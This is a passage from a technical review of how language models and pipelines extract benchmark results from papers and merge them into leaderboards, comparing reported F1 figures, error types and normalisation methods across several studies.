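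In *Exploring the Latest LLMs for Leaderboard Extraction*, Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer (2024) added two OpenAI models for the competition, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, without fine-tuning either. Both accept up to 128,000 tokens, so a full paper fits easily. The figures are again exact-match F1 on first-phase papers.

| Model | Overall, DocTAET | Overall, DocREC | Overall, full paper | Score, DocTAET | Score, DocREC | Score, full paper |
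|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 19.50 | 16.88 | 0.63 | 1.87 | 6.36 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned | 16.84 | 12.75 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 3.04 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1.84 | 5.74 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 4.25 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 9.72 | 14.63 | 14.29 | 2.11 | 10.76 | 11.25 |

GPT-4o's overall F1 was only 0.34 points lower with full papers than with DocREC, although the full papers were almost four times as long. Its F1 for scores was slightly higher with full papers, at 11.25, which was also above AxCell's 9.34, the best figure for scores in the competition's summary of results. Its accuracy in deciding whether a paper reports any results fell from 83.2% with DocREC to 79.6% with full papers in the first phase, and from 87.9% to 79.0% in the second. Distraction by the longer text may explain the drop, but the effect is much smaller than the one the team reported for Mistral.

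GPT-4-Turbo's poor performance needs a different explanation, since Şahinuç and colleagues obtained an F1 of 69 when they used the same model to extract scores on SciLead. With DocTAET, it classified 47.3% of the first-phase papers correctly as having or lacking results, and always replying "unanswerable" would give 46.3%. Its ROUGE-1 of 43 is also close to what that reply would get, so it probably called nearly every paper unanswerable. The fine-tuned models had learned to supply a number even when the text contained no scores. If the team gave GPT-4-Turbo the same templates, about half of which ask for "unanswerable" when the text has no answer, its reply was arguably correct for such texts.

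The setups differed in other ways. Şahinuç and colleagues included tables in the input and scored the output against hand-made records, whereas Kabongo and colleagues scored theirs against the unnormalised entries of Papers with Code. One model's scores differed by 65 points, so none of these figures can be taken as a measure of the model alone.

Kabongo and colleagues concluded that small fine-tuned models can match or beat much larger proprietary ones. Under exact matching, Mistral scores 19.50 and GPT-4o 14.63 when each gets its best input. Under partial matching, with a generous threshold of 50% similarity, they score 28.88 and 28.90. The gap closes because GPT-4o's names are often close to the reference but not identical, whereas Mistral was trained on thousands of Papers with Code labels and learned how the site's volunteers write them. That skill is useful for extending the same site,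 but less so for building a new leaderboard, where a later step can standardise the names but cannot restore a missing score.

Fine-tuning had its clearest advantage in recognising papers without results. Mistral with DocTAET classified 89.7% of papers correctly in the first phase and 96.0% in the second, compared with at most 83.2% and 87.9% for GPT-4o. However, such papers were fairly easy to recognise in this corpus.

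### What later models have changed

The advice to avoid full papers is out of date. In *METALEAD*, Timmer and colleagues write that earlier models needed filtered text because their context windows were small, but that current models benefit from reading the whole paper. In their closed-domain test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 92.7 for the score field. Its F1 for complete records was much lower, at 48.9, but each record has six fields, and the reference annotations include every result in the paper. The test does not isolate the effect of full text, because the systems that filtered their input were also designed for a simpler kind of record.

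Tests of very long inputs support the same view. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered every question that depended on a single fact, 16 at each length, in inputs of 800,000 to one million tokens. A day's 100 new papers in Computation and Language would total about 800,000 tokens. Finding one fact is much easier than collecting 83 results from a paper, however. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that on a harder test, accuracy drops sharply as inputs grow to 128,000 tokens if the model has to read all of the text instead of selected passages. That is more than 16 times the length of an average paper, so the drop matters mainly when many papers go into one prompt.

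Cost is still a reason to shorten the input. Timmer and colleagues argue in the position paper that short texts let people use smaller and cheaper models, and a full paper is about 12 times as long as its DocTAET version. But shortening is only worthwhile if the text still includes the scores. All four models in the competition found more scores with DocREC than with DocTAET.

It is unclear whether fine-tuning is still worthwhile. *METALEAD* covers only models prompted without examples, and Timmer and colleagues leave training on its records to future work. The 43 papers in *METALEAD* would make a very small training set, and a new model trained on the thousands of papers labelled from Papers with Code would learn the same gaps and spellings that Mistral did.

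## Prompted models and multi-step extraction

The fine-tuned Mistral learned what a record should look like from thousands of labelled papers. A prompted model has only its instructions, so they must define each field, specify the answer format and explain which table rows to extract. Some researchers put all of this into one prompt, while others divide the work among several.

### What a prompt contains

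Staudinger and colleagues wrote one of the longer prompts for the CLEF competition. It first tells the model that it is a machine-learning expert. It then defines the four fields and gives hints about where to find them. For example, the task is often in the title or abstract, and the metric in a results table. The model must return a list of JSON objects with one key per field. Each score must be a number without text, and one object may not combine several datasets, metrics or scores. The paper comes at the end of the prompt.

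The rule against combining matters for BART's cell 86.1/89.2, which a correct reply splits into two objects:

```
[{"Task": "Question answering", "Dataset": "SQuAD 2.0",
  "Metric": "Exact match", "Score": "86.1"},
 {"Task": "Question answering", "Dataset": "SQuAD 2.0",
  "Metric": "F1", "Score": "89.2"}]
```

Choosing the rows is harder. The same table lists F1 scores on SQuAD 2.0 of 83.4 for UniLM, 89.4 for RoBERTa and 89.2 for BART. Staudinger and colleagues told the model to take the best score when a paper reports several for one metric, but did not tell it to leave out other people's methods. A model that followed this literally would return RoBERTa's 89.4 as the BART paper's result. Two other groups worded this instruction differently, and their prompts lead to different answers for the same three rows.

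| Prompt | Results requested | F1 scores to return |
|---|---|---|
| Staudinger and colleagues | The best score for each metric | 89.4 |
| Şahinuç and colleagues | The best scores of the paper's own methods | 89.2 |
| Timmer and colleagues, MetaLead | Every result, labelled by type | 83.4, 89.4 and 89.2 |

Under the MetaLead prompt, the model should also label UniLM and RoBERTa as baselines and BART as the proposed method, and name the training and test datasets separately.

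A prompt can also include worked examples. Staudinger and colleagues used three, including a paper on programming languages for which the correct answer is an empty list. Another contains a mistake. Its text names two datasets, 20 Newsgroups and AG's Corpus, and gives F1 scores of 82.7 and 75.1 "on the respective datasets". The example answer assigns 82.7 to AG News and 75.1 to 20 Newsgroups, the reverse of what the text implies. With only three examples, this mistake could do some harm.

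### GPT-3.5 against AxCell

The Vienna team ran these prompts with the language models GPT-3.5 and Mistral and compared the results with AxCell's. The table gives exact-match results, averaged over the four fields, for both phases of the competition. The second phase tested new combinations.

| System | Phase | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxCell | 1 | 44.02 | 13.90 | 21.13 |
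| GPT-3.5, no examples | 1 | 8.64 | 11.43 | 9.84 |
| AxCell | 2 | 36.36 | 6.21 | 10.60 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 2 | 12.82 | 9.89 | 11.16 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples, selected sections | 2 | 11.78 | 3.77 | 5.71 |
| Mistral, no examples | 2 | 8.05 | 4.42 | 5.71 |
| Mistral, no examples, lists of known names | 2 | 11.64 | 8.37 | 9.74 |

In the first phase, GPT-3.5 found nearly as many of the reference entries as AxCell, but it returned so many wrong ones that its precision was only a fifth of AxCell's. In the second phase, GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher F1, mainly because AxCell's halved. Staudinger and colleagues conclude that worked examples help, but they compared the same model on the same papers with and without examples only once, and both runs scored about 0.3.

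Those two runs used a filter that discards papers without a section on results, experiments or evaluation. GPT-3.5 did far worse with the filter. In the first phase, its F1 dropped from 9.84 to 0.50. The team suspects that filtering misled the model. The filter alone can hardly be responsible, because AxCell and Mistral also used it and their scores did not collapse. The published precision and recall also imply that the filter kept 48 of the 50 papers with results among the 100 validation papers. A fault elsewhere in the filtered GPT-3.5 runs seems more likely.

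Staudinger and colleagues also gave the models the names of Papers with Code tasks and datasets that occur in each paper. They report that this made results worse. GPT-3.5's F1 did fall, from 11.16 to 2.99, but Mistral's rose from 5.71 to 9.74, so the names may help some models.

The team's sample outputs show the typical errors. For the image-classification paper whose 95.02 percent correct AxCell had turned into an error rate, GPT-3.5 returned "CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100" as a single dataset, with one accuracy of 96.74% for both, although the rules forbade combining datasets. It also listed a metric called "Epoch Divergence" with the score "None". For a paper on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, it gave "exceeding practicing radiologists" as the score for accuracy. Adding worked examples did not cure this, and the model then returned "increase in AUROC" as a score. (AUROC measures how well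 a classifier separates two groups.)

Some apparent errors may not be the model's. For a paper on image search, Mistral returned all three reference scores (68.29, 31.12 and 52.76), but none of the three records was completely correct because it called the task "k-Nearest-Neighbor (kNN) search" where the reference has "Image Classification". It also added a triplet accuracy of 87.16 that the team could not find in the paper. For the pneumonia paper, GPT-3.5 gave an AUROC of 0.7680 where the reference has 0.844. The number is so precise that GPT-3.5 probably took a different result from the paper rather than inventing one.

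The 5% overlap between AxCell's training data and the competition's test papers probably explains little of its lead, because AxCell learned from its training papers how to label tables and cells, not which scores each paper reports. AxCell benefits more from choosing task, dataset and metric names from a list taken from Papers with Code, which is also the source of the reference records, while GPT-3.5 had to guess how the site spells them. Partial matching removes some of this disadvantage, but GPT-3.5 still trailed by 14.02 to 22.62.

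### Four models on SciLead

Better models closed the gap in the same year. Şahinuç and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo and three open models on the 43 hand-annotated SciLead papers. They used the same prompt for each model, then a second prompt to match each extracted name to a fixed list. The language models read PDFs, while AxCell had the advantage of LaTeX source. AxCell's results cover only the 36 papers for which the team could obtain that source.

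| System | F1, task, dataset and metric together | F1, score alone | F1, complete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxCell | 35.12 | 26.18 | 19.26 |
| Llama-2 70B | 35.37 | 27.12 | 11.81 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.97 | 43.13 | 23.10 |
| Llama-3 70B | 74.77 | 43.96 | 30.78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.75 | 69.26 | 55.27 |

Llama-3 was slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo at identifying which combinations of task, dataset and metric a paper reports, but it produced far fewer complete records. Nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's lead in complete records therefore came from extracting the scores more accurately.

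Şahinuç and colleagues then examined 58 wrong scores from the five papers on which GPT-4 Turbo did worst. In 19 cases, the model took a value from the wrong place in the tables, such as a development-set score or a result that was not the paper's best. The appendix caused another 18 errors. In the other 21 cases, the model missed the result altogether, often along with an error in another field. None of the three categories covers misread digits. The sample is small and comes from the papers with the worst results, but it suggests that in 2024 GPT-4 Turbo was already failing mainly at selecting the right results.

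When the team added one paper with its correct records to the prompt as a worked example, F1 for metrics rose by 7.2 points, but F1 for complete records fell from 55.27 to 51.02. The example also took up part of the input while giving the model little information about the tables in other papers.

The team also ran GPT-4 Turbo on papers outside SciLead, 339 from the EACL 2024 conference and 12 from medicine, and checked 24 of the resulting leaderboards by hand. Tasks were correct in 84% of cases, datasets and metrics in 92%, and scores in only 48%.

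### MetaLead and the request for every result

Asking a model for a paper's best result requires it to compare rows and decide which method is the paper's own. Asking for every result avoids that choice but makes the answer much longer. In MetaLead, Timmer and colleagues tested eight models this way, without examples in the prompt. They converted each PDF to text with PyMuPDF, removed the references and appendix, and gave the model the rest. They counted a record as correct only if all six fields matched.

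| Model | F1, complete records, closed | F1, complete records, open | Score precision, closed | Score recall, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.89 | 25.48 | 88.40 | 99.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.21 | 14.14 | 93.93 | 67.22 |
| o4-mini | 39.42 | 29.99 | 96.82 | 72.02 |
| Mistral Large | 28.21 | 26.60 | 93.65 | 47.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.96 | 25.78 | 95.67 | 49.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.98 | 9.90 | 97.92 | 34.67 |
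| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.19 | 16.81 | 89.16 | 95.92 |
| GPT-4o | 13.93 | 12.61 | 95.23 | 24.11 |

Between 88% and 98% of the scores that the models returned matched a score in the reference for the same paper. Recall varied much more, from 24% for GPT-4o to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly in part because the full output is long. A record with six labelled fields takes perhaps 60 tokens, so the average paper's 83 records need about 5,000. Timmer and colleagues chose only models that could write at least that much, but a model can still stop early.

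Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of a model extracting correct scores but labeling them wrongly. It found 96% of the scores, but its F1 for complete records was 18.19. Its F1 for the test dataset was only 55.83, so it often attached a correct score to the wrong dataset or wrote the dataset's name differently from the reference. For example, some models wrote "CoNLL-2003 English (test)" where others wrote "CoNLL-2003 English".

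Labelling was also the main source of error in the open domain, where the models had no lists. GPT-4.1's F1 for scores was about the same in the open domain as in the closed one (77.13 and 74.16), but its F1 for task names fell from 98.33 to 54.23, and its F1 for complete records fell from 40.21 to 14.14. The choice of model matters less than the paper's text suggests. Two open models, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, beat three of the six proprietary models in the closed domain and five of the six in the open domain, although Timmer and colleagues write that all the proprietary models beat the open ones.

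Timmer and colleagues reran the SciLead pipeline, which retrieves selected passages, using GPT-4.1 and a prompt adapted to the six fields. It reached an F1 of 18.10, against 40.21 when GPT-4.1 received the whole text and a simple prompt. The pipeline was slightly better at finding scores (79.21 against 74.16) but much worse at identifying test datasets (an F1 of 39.81 against 74.02). Retrieval apparently kept the tables but dropped the sentences that explain which data they describe.

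GPT-4.1 also made errors in the type label. Among records that were otherwise correct, it recognised 90% of the baselines but labelled 24% of the proposed methods as variations and 12% of the variations as proposed methods. Authors often write "our approach" for both proposed methods and variations. A leaderboard that keeps only proposed methods would therefore lose some of the papers' main results, but would rarely credit a paper with a competitor's score.

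MetaLead's figures understate how well extraction can work, for two reasons. First, PyMuPDF does not recover table structure well. PyMuPDF4LLM, a tool based on it, scored only 5.25 out of 10 in Horn and Keuper's comparison, so some of the wrong labels may come from scrambled columns that no model could repair. Second, the newest models tested date from the spring of 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

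### A pipeline for graph learning

Ritzert's pipeline reads tables from LaTeX and divides extraction into smaller questions. It covers graph learning, which applies machine learning to networks such as social connections or molecules. By 15 October 2026 it had extracted 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers, about 31 per paper.

He found the papers by starting from a few well-known ones and following citations in both directions. Each candidate then goes through four steps.

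1. **Screening.** A keyword search looks for terms such as "graph neural network". GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then reads the title and abstract and decides whether the paper is about graph learning.
2. **Finding datasets.** The program downloads the LaTeX source and locates the table environments. Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model from Google, reads the introduction, the experiments section, and the caption, first row and first column of each table. It lists the datasets for which the paper reports results.
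3. **Choosing tables.** In the same reply, Gemma matches each dataset to the tables that contain its results.
4. **Extracting results.** Gemma reads the chosen tables again, once per dataset, and returns each method with its score and standard deviation. It leaves out ablations.

A paper that reports results on six datasets needs eight model calls: one for screening, one for datasets and tables, and six for extraction, one for each dataset. Each extraction prompt includes the dataset's usual task, metric and data split, and the model records the task, metric and split used for each result. A program then rejects results that don't match, along with those from special settings, such as tests in which an attacker alters the graph.

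Each extraction call specifies the dataset, and the model fills in only a method and a score. It therefore cannot confuse SQuAD 1.1 with SQuAD 2.0 as it can in a single long reply, though it can still read the wrong column. Ritzert also tried requesting all the results in a single prompt and found this less reliable, but he gives no figures for the difference.

The models run on two NVIDIA A100 graphics cards and process about 20 papers an hour. At that rate, a day's 100 new papers in Computation and Language would take five hours. Ritzert describes the current version as wasteful with tokens, and a full rerun takes about three days.

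### How well the graph-learning pipeline works

Ritzert checked each step separately, mostly on ten papers at a time. For screening, he checked ten papers that had passed without contributing results and 20 that had failed despite containing relevant words. The model's decision was right in all 30. Only about half of the papers that pass screening contribute results, because the screening question is broad and many graph-learning papers cover problems that the leaderboard does not track.

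His copying test used a table of 26 methods on Penn94, a social-network dataset. The six models made no errors but disagreed about which rows to include. GLM-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B and the Gemma model used in the pipeline extracted every row, while MiniMax-M3, Llama 3.3 70B and a larger Gemma model left out the same nine. The omitted rows were versions of other methods in the table, trained on small batches or on samples of the graph.

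The three models that left out the nine rows recorded an accuracy of 80.79% for LINK, one of the simpler methods, although its small-batch version reached 81.61%, the paper's best for LINK. The top result in the table was unaffected, since every model extracted LINKX at 84.71%. Ritzert thinks the rows should count but concedes that they are easy to mistake for ablations. The larger Gemma model skipped them and the smaller one did not, perhaps only because he had adapted the prompt to the smaller one.

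He then compared the six models on ten papers. Outside QM9, a dataset of molecules whose results come in several units, the extracted values differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 pairwise comparisons. These differences came from confusing settings, variants, rows or columns. The comparison measures agreement between models, not correctness, so a mistake that all six made would not show up. It also covers only rows that both models in a pair had extracted.

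The main test compared the pipeline's output with ten papers that he had annotated by hand.

| What the test measured | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets found | 100% | 62.1% |
| Methods found | 98.7% | 86.2% |
| Complete results, end to end | 99.2% | 63.9% |

Almost everything the pipeline extracts is correct, but it misses more than a third of the results. This is mainly because its compatibility checks discard many valid results whose task, metric or split seems not to match. Before these checks, the model had found 96.1% of the datasets, with lower precision. Ritzert set the checks to reject doubtful cases, which is sensible for a leaderboard, but part of a table can then enter the database without the rest. He plans to add a verification step and to judge compatibility once per dataset instead of once per result.

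The 99.2% needs some caution because Ritzert calculated it after removing rows he already knew were incompatible, and he lists incompatible results on the same leaderboard as one of the pipeline's two main limitations. Ten papers are also too few to establish such a high rate with any certainty. If the recall holds for the whole collection, the leaderboard should list about 43,000 results from the 885 papers, not 27,723.

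### Other pipelines and agents

Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, used a similar division of work to collect test results for GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Their program scanned more than 300,000 arXiv papers from 2023 and 2024 and kept the LaTeX tables that mentioned one of the four models. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the tables with benchmark results. GPT-4o extracted the records, then searched the rest of the paper for details that tables leave out, such as how many examples the prompt contained. This produced 18,127 records from 1,737 papers.

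The run took a day and cost less than $500. Experts took 7 minutes and 50 seconds per table to do the same extraction by hand, which comes to about 350 hours for the 2,694 tables. Two doctoral students checked 40 records and found that all of the metrics, 98.8% of the scores and 95% of the dataset names were correct. Accuracy was lowest, at 86.3%, for the prompting method, which authors describe in many ways. The check covered only records the system had produced, so Park and colleagues do not report how many rows it missed.

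*LAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a leaderboard on request for a given topic. It sorts each paper's tables into main results, ablations and others, using one example of each type, and extracts results only from the main ones. It also records the experimental settings, so that readers can see whether two methods were tested under the same conditions. With GPT-4o, a leaderboard of 20 entries took two minutes, against 19 minutes by hand. The entries had 70% precision and 68% recall for relevance to the topic, and people and language models rated the leaderboards for quality, but these measures do not show whether the extracted results are correct.

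Adding steps does not always improve extraction. *LitXBench* (Chong and Colindres, 2026) tested extraction on 19 papers about metal alloys, with 1,426 measurements. Recent general models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro beat existing multi-step pipelines by up to 0.37 in F1. The pipelines attached each measurement to the alloy's composition, but an alloy's properties also depend on how it was heated or worked. If a pipeline's first step leaves out such a detail, later steps cannot restore it. The same could happen with machine learning papers if the first step lists datasets but not the splits or extra training data, as with UniLM's two results on SQuAD 2.0. Ritzert's prompts avoid part of this problem by recording the split for each result.

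An agent is a model that chooses its own next step and uses tools such as file search. It might avoid the problem by going back to the paper when something is missing. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* describes such a system for physics.

The 2026 paper uses an agent for extraction by default, keeps a fixed pipeline as a baseline, and requires a person to approve each result before it enters the repository.

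The relaunched Papers with Code also uses agents to read papers. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, reported about 3,000 results a week after the launch. The site uses AI to add results and tags to any paper that someone submits. Niels checks the agents' results personally for now, and so far has covered mainly papers already known to be state of the art. Neither project has published accuracy figures.

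### Missed rows and copied numbers

Evidence from outside leaderboard extraction also suggests that models now make more errors by missing rows than by miscopying them. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, a 2026 survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, nine researchers and a language model extracted the same kind of result from 90 papers. The researchers found an average of 13.86 rows per paper, and the model found 4.31. Of the values the model extracted, 91% were within 0.05 of a human's.

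Both figures are harder to interpret than they look. The human rows combine the work of two annotators per paper, so a result that the two described differently may count twice. Annotators counted the same number of rows in only 21.1% of papers, so people don't agree on what a row is either. A margin of 0.05 is wide for values mostly between 0 and 1, since it would treat 0.85 and 0.89 as the same.

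*VAREX* (2026) found a similar pattern in general documents. It tested 20 models on filling in fields from document images, and most errors were complete misses rather than near-matches. The best model got 98.0% of the fields right.

Earlier results are too limited to establish when choosing and labelling scores became a larger problem than copying them correctly. GPT-3.5 put phrases and "None" in the score field, which current models rarely do, but nobody has run the 2024 and 2026 models on the same tables and sorted their errors into miscopied, missed and mislabelled records. AxCell copied cells directly from the source, so it could not misread a number, but it still lost 43% of its semantic segmentation records to a wrong task, dataset or metric. Choosing and labelling may always have been the larger problem, with language models that wrote numbers from memory adding copying errors for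 a few years.

Models still have difficulty copying numbers from graphs. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) tested nine general models on 300 charts of six types. They scored between 79.1% and 96.0%, compared with 74.3% for DePlot, a model built for the task. A value counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true one. By that standard, any reading from about 84.7 to 93.7 would be correct for BART's F1 of 89.2, and that range includes RoBERTa's 89.4 and UniLM's 87.6 with extra training questions. Carstensen advises checking every value against its figure, and a leaderboard that ranks methods by tenths of a point would have to leave such readings out.

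## Merging records into a leaderboard and keeping it correct

After extraction, a program has to decide which records belong on the same leaderboard, convert their scores to the same unit and sort them. Timmer and colleagues note in their position paper that most research on automatic leaderboards does not describe this step. It deserves more attention, because a bad merge can put the wrong paper first even if the model extracted every score correctly.

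### One name for each task, dataset and metric

Two records can share a leaderboard only if their task, dataset and metric names match. Some papers use "named entity recognition" where others use "name tagging", and new datasets appear under short names, long names and misspellings. Name normalisation maps the variants for each task, dataset or metric to a single name.

Merging records can fail in two ways. If a program treats one dataset as two, it splits the leaderboard, and each half has its own best result. If it treats two datasets as one, it ranks scores from an easier test alongside scores from a harder one. For example, the 2018 paper by Xin and colleagues reports an F1 of 91.64 for recognising names in English and 79.43 in German. Filing the English record under German would overstate the system's German result by about 12 points.

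Şahinuç and colleagues normalise names by giving a language model a list of known names and an extracted name to match against it. They tested this in three settings that differ in how much of the list exists at the start.

With all names given, the prompt contains the full list, for example all 23 tasks in SciLead, and then an input such as "POS Tagging". The model should answer "Part-of-Speech (POS) Tagging". If nothing on the list fits, it answers "None" and the program discards the record. This method suits a site that only updates existing leaderboards, but it would discard all results on new datasets.

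When only some names are given, the researchers remove a few tasks and datasets from the list to simulate new ones. If the model finds no match for a name, it returns the name unchanged, and the program adds it to the list. For example, if "Named Entity Recognition (NER)" is missing and the first paper on the task writes "NER", the program adds "NER", and later papers on the same task should map to it.

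In a cold start, the program is given no names, so the list begins empty and grows in the same way. If the first summarisation paper calls its task "Summary Generation", the program files a later paper on "Document Summarization" under that name.

The procedure never revisits a decision, so an early mistake affects every later paper. A dataset wrongly split into two entries is easier to repair than two datasets wrongly merged, because a curator only has to join two lists. Undoing a merge means going back to the papers, unless the database also stores each record's original wording. A cautious system would therefore create a new entry whenever the match is doubtful, and keep the original names.

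A cheaper method converts each name into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the known name with the closest vector. On records extracted by GPT-4 Turbo, this gave an F1 of 49.26 for complete records, against 55.27 when GPT-4 Turbo matched the names itself. For the weaker models Llama-2 and Mixtral, matching by vector did better than matching by the model. Şahinuç and colleagues used this method only with the full list, because it always picks a known name and so cannot recognise a new one.

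### How closely the results matched the true leaderboards

The next table compares the finished leaderboards with SciLead's 27 reference leaderboards, using the four measures defined earlier. All figures are percentages.

| Names given | Model | Leaderboard recall | Paper coverage | Result coverage | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | GPT-4 Turbo | 100.00 | 70.37 | 51.79 | 53.87 |
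| All | Llama-3 70B | 96.30 | 79.18 | 29.30 | 25.49 |
| Some | GPT-4 Turbo | 88.89 | 55.92 | 40.06 | 43.71 |
| Some | Llama-3 70B | 92.59 | 61.90 | 19.01 | 19.52 |
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 81.48 | 58.74 | 46.13 | 48.15 |
| None | Llama-3 70B | 79.01 | 58.78 | 17.18 | 17.63 |

When given all the names, GPT-4 Turbo built every leaderboard, but it would typically place only three or four of the roughly five papers on a SciLead leaderboard, with the correct score for two or three. Llama-3 placed more papers but got fewer scores right, so its rankings were only about half as close to the true ones. AxCell, the 2020 pipeline, had an average overlap of 11.93.

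Surprisingly, GPT-4 Turbo did better when it started with an empty list of leaderboard names than with a partial one. The difference was largest on the ten leaderboards whose names the researchers had removed, where result coverage was 43.11 with the empty list and 33.50 with the partial one. Şahinuç and colleagues traced some of the errors to similar names. When "CoNLL-2003 - English" was missing from the list, the model sometimes chose "CoNLL-2003 - German" instead of adding a new entry.

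The advantage of an empty list is not robust, however. When the researchers also counted leaderboards with only two papers, GPT-4 Turbo had a higher average overlap with the partial list (44.10) than with the empty one (37.94). The cold-start figures also varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points in leaderboard recall across the three random orders of the papers.

Both settings with missing names also get help a real site would not have. A new leaderboard may have a different name from the reference one, so a second prompt shows the model the reference leaderboards and asks which one matches. If the system had split one leaderboard into two, this step could map both halves to the same reference and hide the mistake. The leaderboards would therefore probably look more fragmented to a visitor than the scores suggest.

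Other errors came from how papers describe their tasks. The model once filed "Named Entity Recognition" under "Syntactic Information Extraction". It sometimes extracted intent detection and slot filling as two tasks, although SciLead treats them as one. Some papers name only GLUE, a collection of language tests, without its individual tasks, so their results never reached the right leaderboards. The system assigned 72% of the recent papers outside SciLead to the right leaderboard, with 59% for NLP and 100% for the small medical sample.

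MetaLead, with its six-field records, is a much harder test. In the closed-domain test by Timmer and colleagues, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rebuilt 49.46% of the leaderboards, with an average overlap of only 7.99. In the open domain, where models get no list of names, the best leaderboard recall was 25.19%, from o4-mini. The scoring also requires the correct result type, so a proposed method mislabelled as a variation counts towards the wrong leaderboard. The smaller figures in the comparison need some caution, because Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro have identical open-domain values for three of the four measures, which looks like a copying error.

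### Direction and units

To sort a leaderboard, a program must know whether higher or lower scores are better. Singh and colleagues list this among the problems that extraction research has mostly neglected. If the program keeps only each paper's best result, a mistake makes it pick each paper's worst score and then rank the papers in reverse. This can easily happen in speech recognition, where one leaderboard can include both kinds of metric. Word error rate, the share of words a system gets wrong, should be low, while the inverse real-time factor, the amount of audio a system processes per second of computing, should be high.

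A hand-made table can record whether higher or lower is better for common metrics, but Papers with Code had 2,958 metric names in June 2023. For the rest, a program could check which numbers are bold in results tables. If the bold number is usually the lowest in its column, lower is probably better.

Units cause similar problems. Şahinuç and colleagues convert fractions to percentages only for a fixed list of metrics, such as F1 and accuracy, and leave others, such as perplexity, unchanged. This is safe for accuracy because few published systems score below 1%, but it would be unsafe for error rates, where a printed 0.5 can mean 0.5% or 50%. The other values in the column usually show which is meant, since a column that also contains 3.2 cannot consist of fractions.

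No such rule covers physical quantities. Ritzert ran into unit problems with QM9, a dataset of molecules. An energy error of 0.04 electronvolts equals 40 millielectronvolts, but a program that ignores units will treat 0.04 as a thousand times better than 40.

### Test splits, training data and protocol

Two scores with the same task, dataset and metric may still come from different experiments, as UniLM's two results on SQuAD 2.0 do. According to Ritzert, even people find it hard to tell whether two results are compatible.

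One solution is to make the leaderboards narrower, as MetaLead does with a separate leaderboard for each pairing of training and test data. This makes the results on each leaderboard more comparable but leaves fewer entries to rank.

Timmer and colleagues suggest storing every result with its details so that readers can choose which ones to compare. One reader could see only systems trained and tested on the same kind of data, while another could include the rest. They give the example of a company that needs a system for recognising names. The best results on one leaderboard are 91.62 and 90.32, but a baseline reaches 90.20 and may be much cheaper to run. A site that stored only the best result from each paper would not show the baseline.

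A coding agent's score depends on both the language model and the harness, the program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The relaunched Papers with Code therefore reports harnesses for benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents work on the command line.

LAG, a system by Wu and colleagues, builds leaderboards on request and records settings for every entry. It searches arXiv for a topic, drops papers published before a chosen date, and keeps the five datasets that occur most often. It then builds a leaderboard for each dataset, with one entry per paper. It repeats the process several times, and a language model selects the best version.

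One published LAG leaderboard covers 20 papers from 2024 on outlining part of the heart in medical scans when only some of the training scans have labels. LAG recorded the amount of labelled data, which matters a great deal for this task. One method, SDCL, reaches a Dice score (a measure of overlap with the correct outline) of 92.35 with eight of 80 scans (10%) labelled, while another scores 91.82 with 20% labelled. A reader can see that SDCL had the harder task, but the leaderboard still mixes the two conditions.

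The example also shows that the judging step is a weak test of the leaderboard. The language model that selects the final version rates only how complete, recent and well structured a leaderboard is. The entries are not sorted by any of the four metrics, so the reader has to find the best result. LAG also missed one paper's boundary-distance score because the metric was labeled "95HD" instead of "HD". In another example, on image quality, LAG dropped several metrics when the list grew from five papers to 20, because too many papers did not report them.

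### Baselines, ablations and versions

More than half of the results in MetaLead belong to baselines. Some are copied from earlier papers, and others come from rerunning the old method. A copied score adds no evidence and may contain a mistake, which could explain why the BART and UniLM papers give slightly different scores for BERT. A rerun is a new measurement and can differ from the original for good reasons, such as better tuning.

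The simplest policy is to keep only a paper's own methods, as SciLead does. The graph-learning leaderboard also keeps baselines, partly to show how well older methods can do. Keeping baselines means that method names must match too. Ritzert uses a language model to file "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" under GCN, a standard graph neural network. A GCN with additional connections between layers is a less clear case, and he generally trusts authors to rename a method when they change it substantially. In his ten-paper test, the model merged some variants from a table but not others.

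Keeping baselines also lets the database include results from papers that are not on arXiv, when later arXiv papers copy them.

Removing part of a method usually lowers the score, so a program that keeps only each paper's best result discards most ablations. Variations that add something are more likely to distort the top of a leaderboard, as UniLM's extra questions show. Language models cannot yet reliably tell these types of result apart. In MetaLead, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right type for 73% of the results whose other fields were correct.

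Many papers appear both on arXiv and at a conference. BART was on arXiv in 2019 and in conference proceedings in 2020. A site that counts these as two papers lists the same score twice, and one that uses only the conference date dates the result a year late. Authors can also revise a paper after posting it, and numbers can change between versions, as AxCell's count of labelled tables did.

LAG identifies papers by title, which fails if the title changes. The arXiv identifier is safer because it stays the same across versions. A tracker could take the score from the latest version and the date from the version where that score first appeared.

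### Ranking papers without reading their scores

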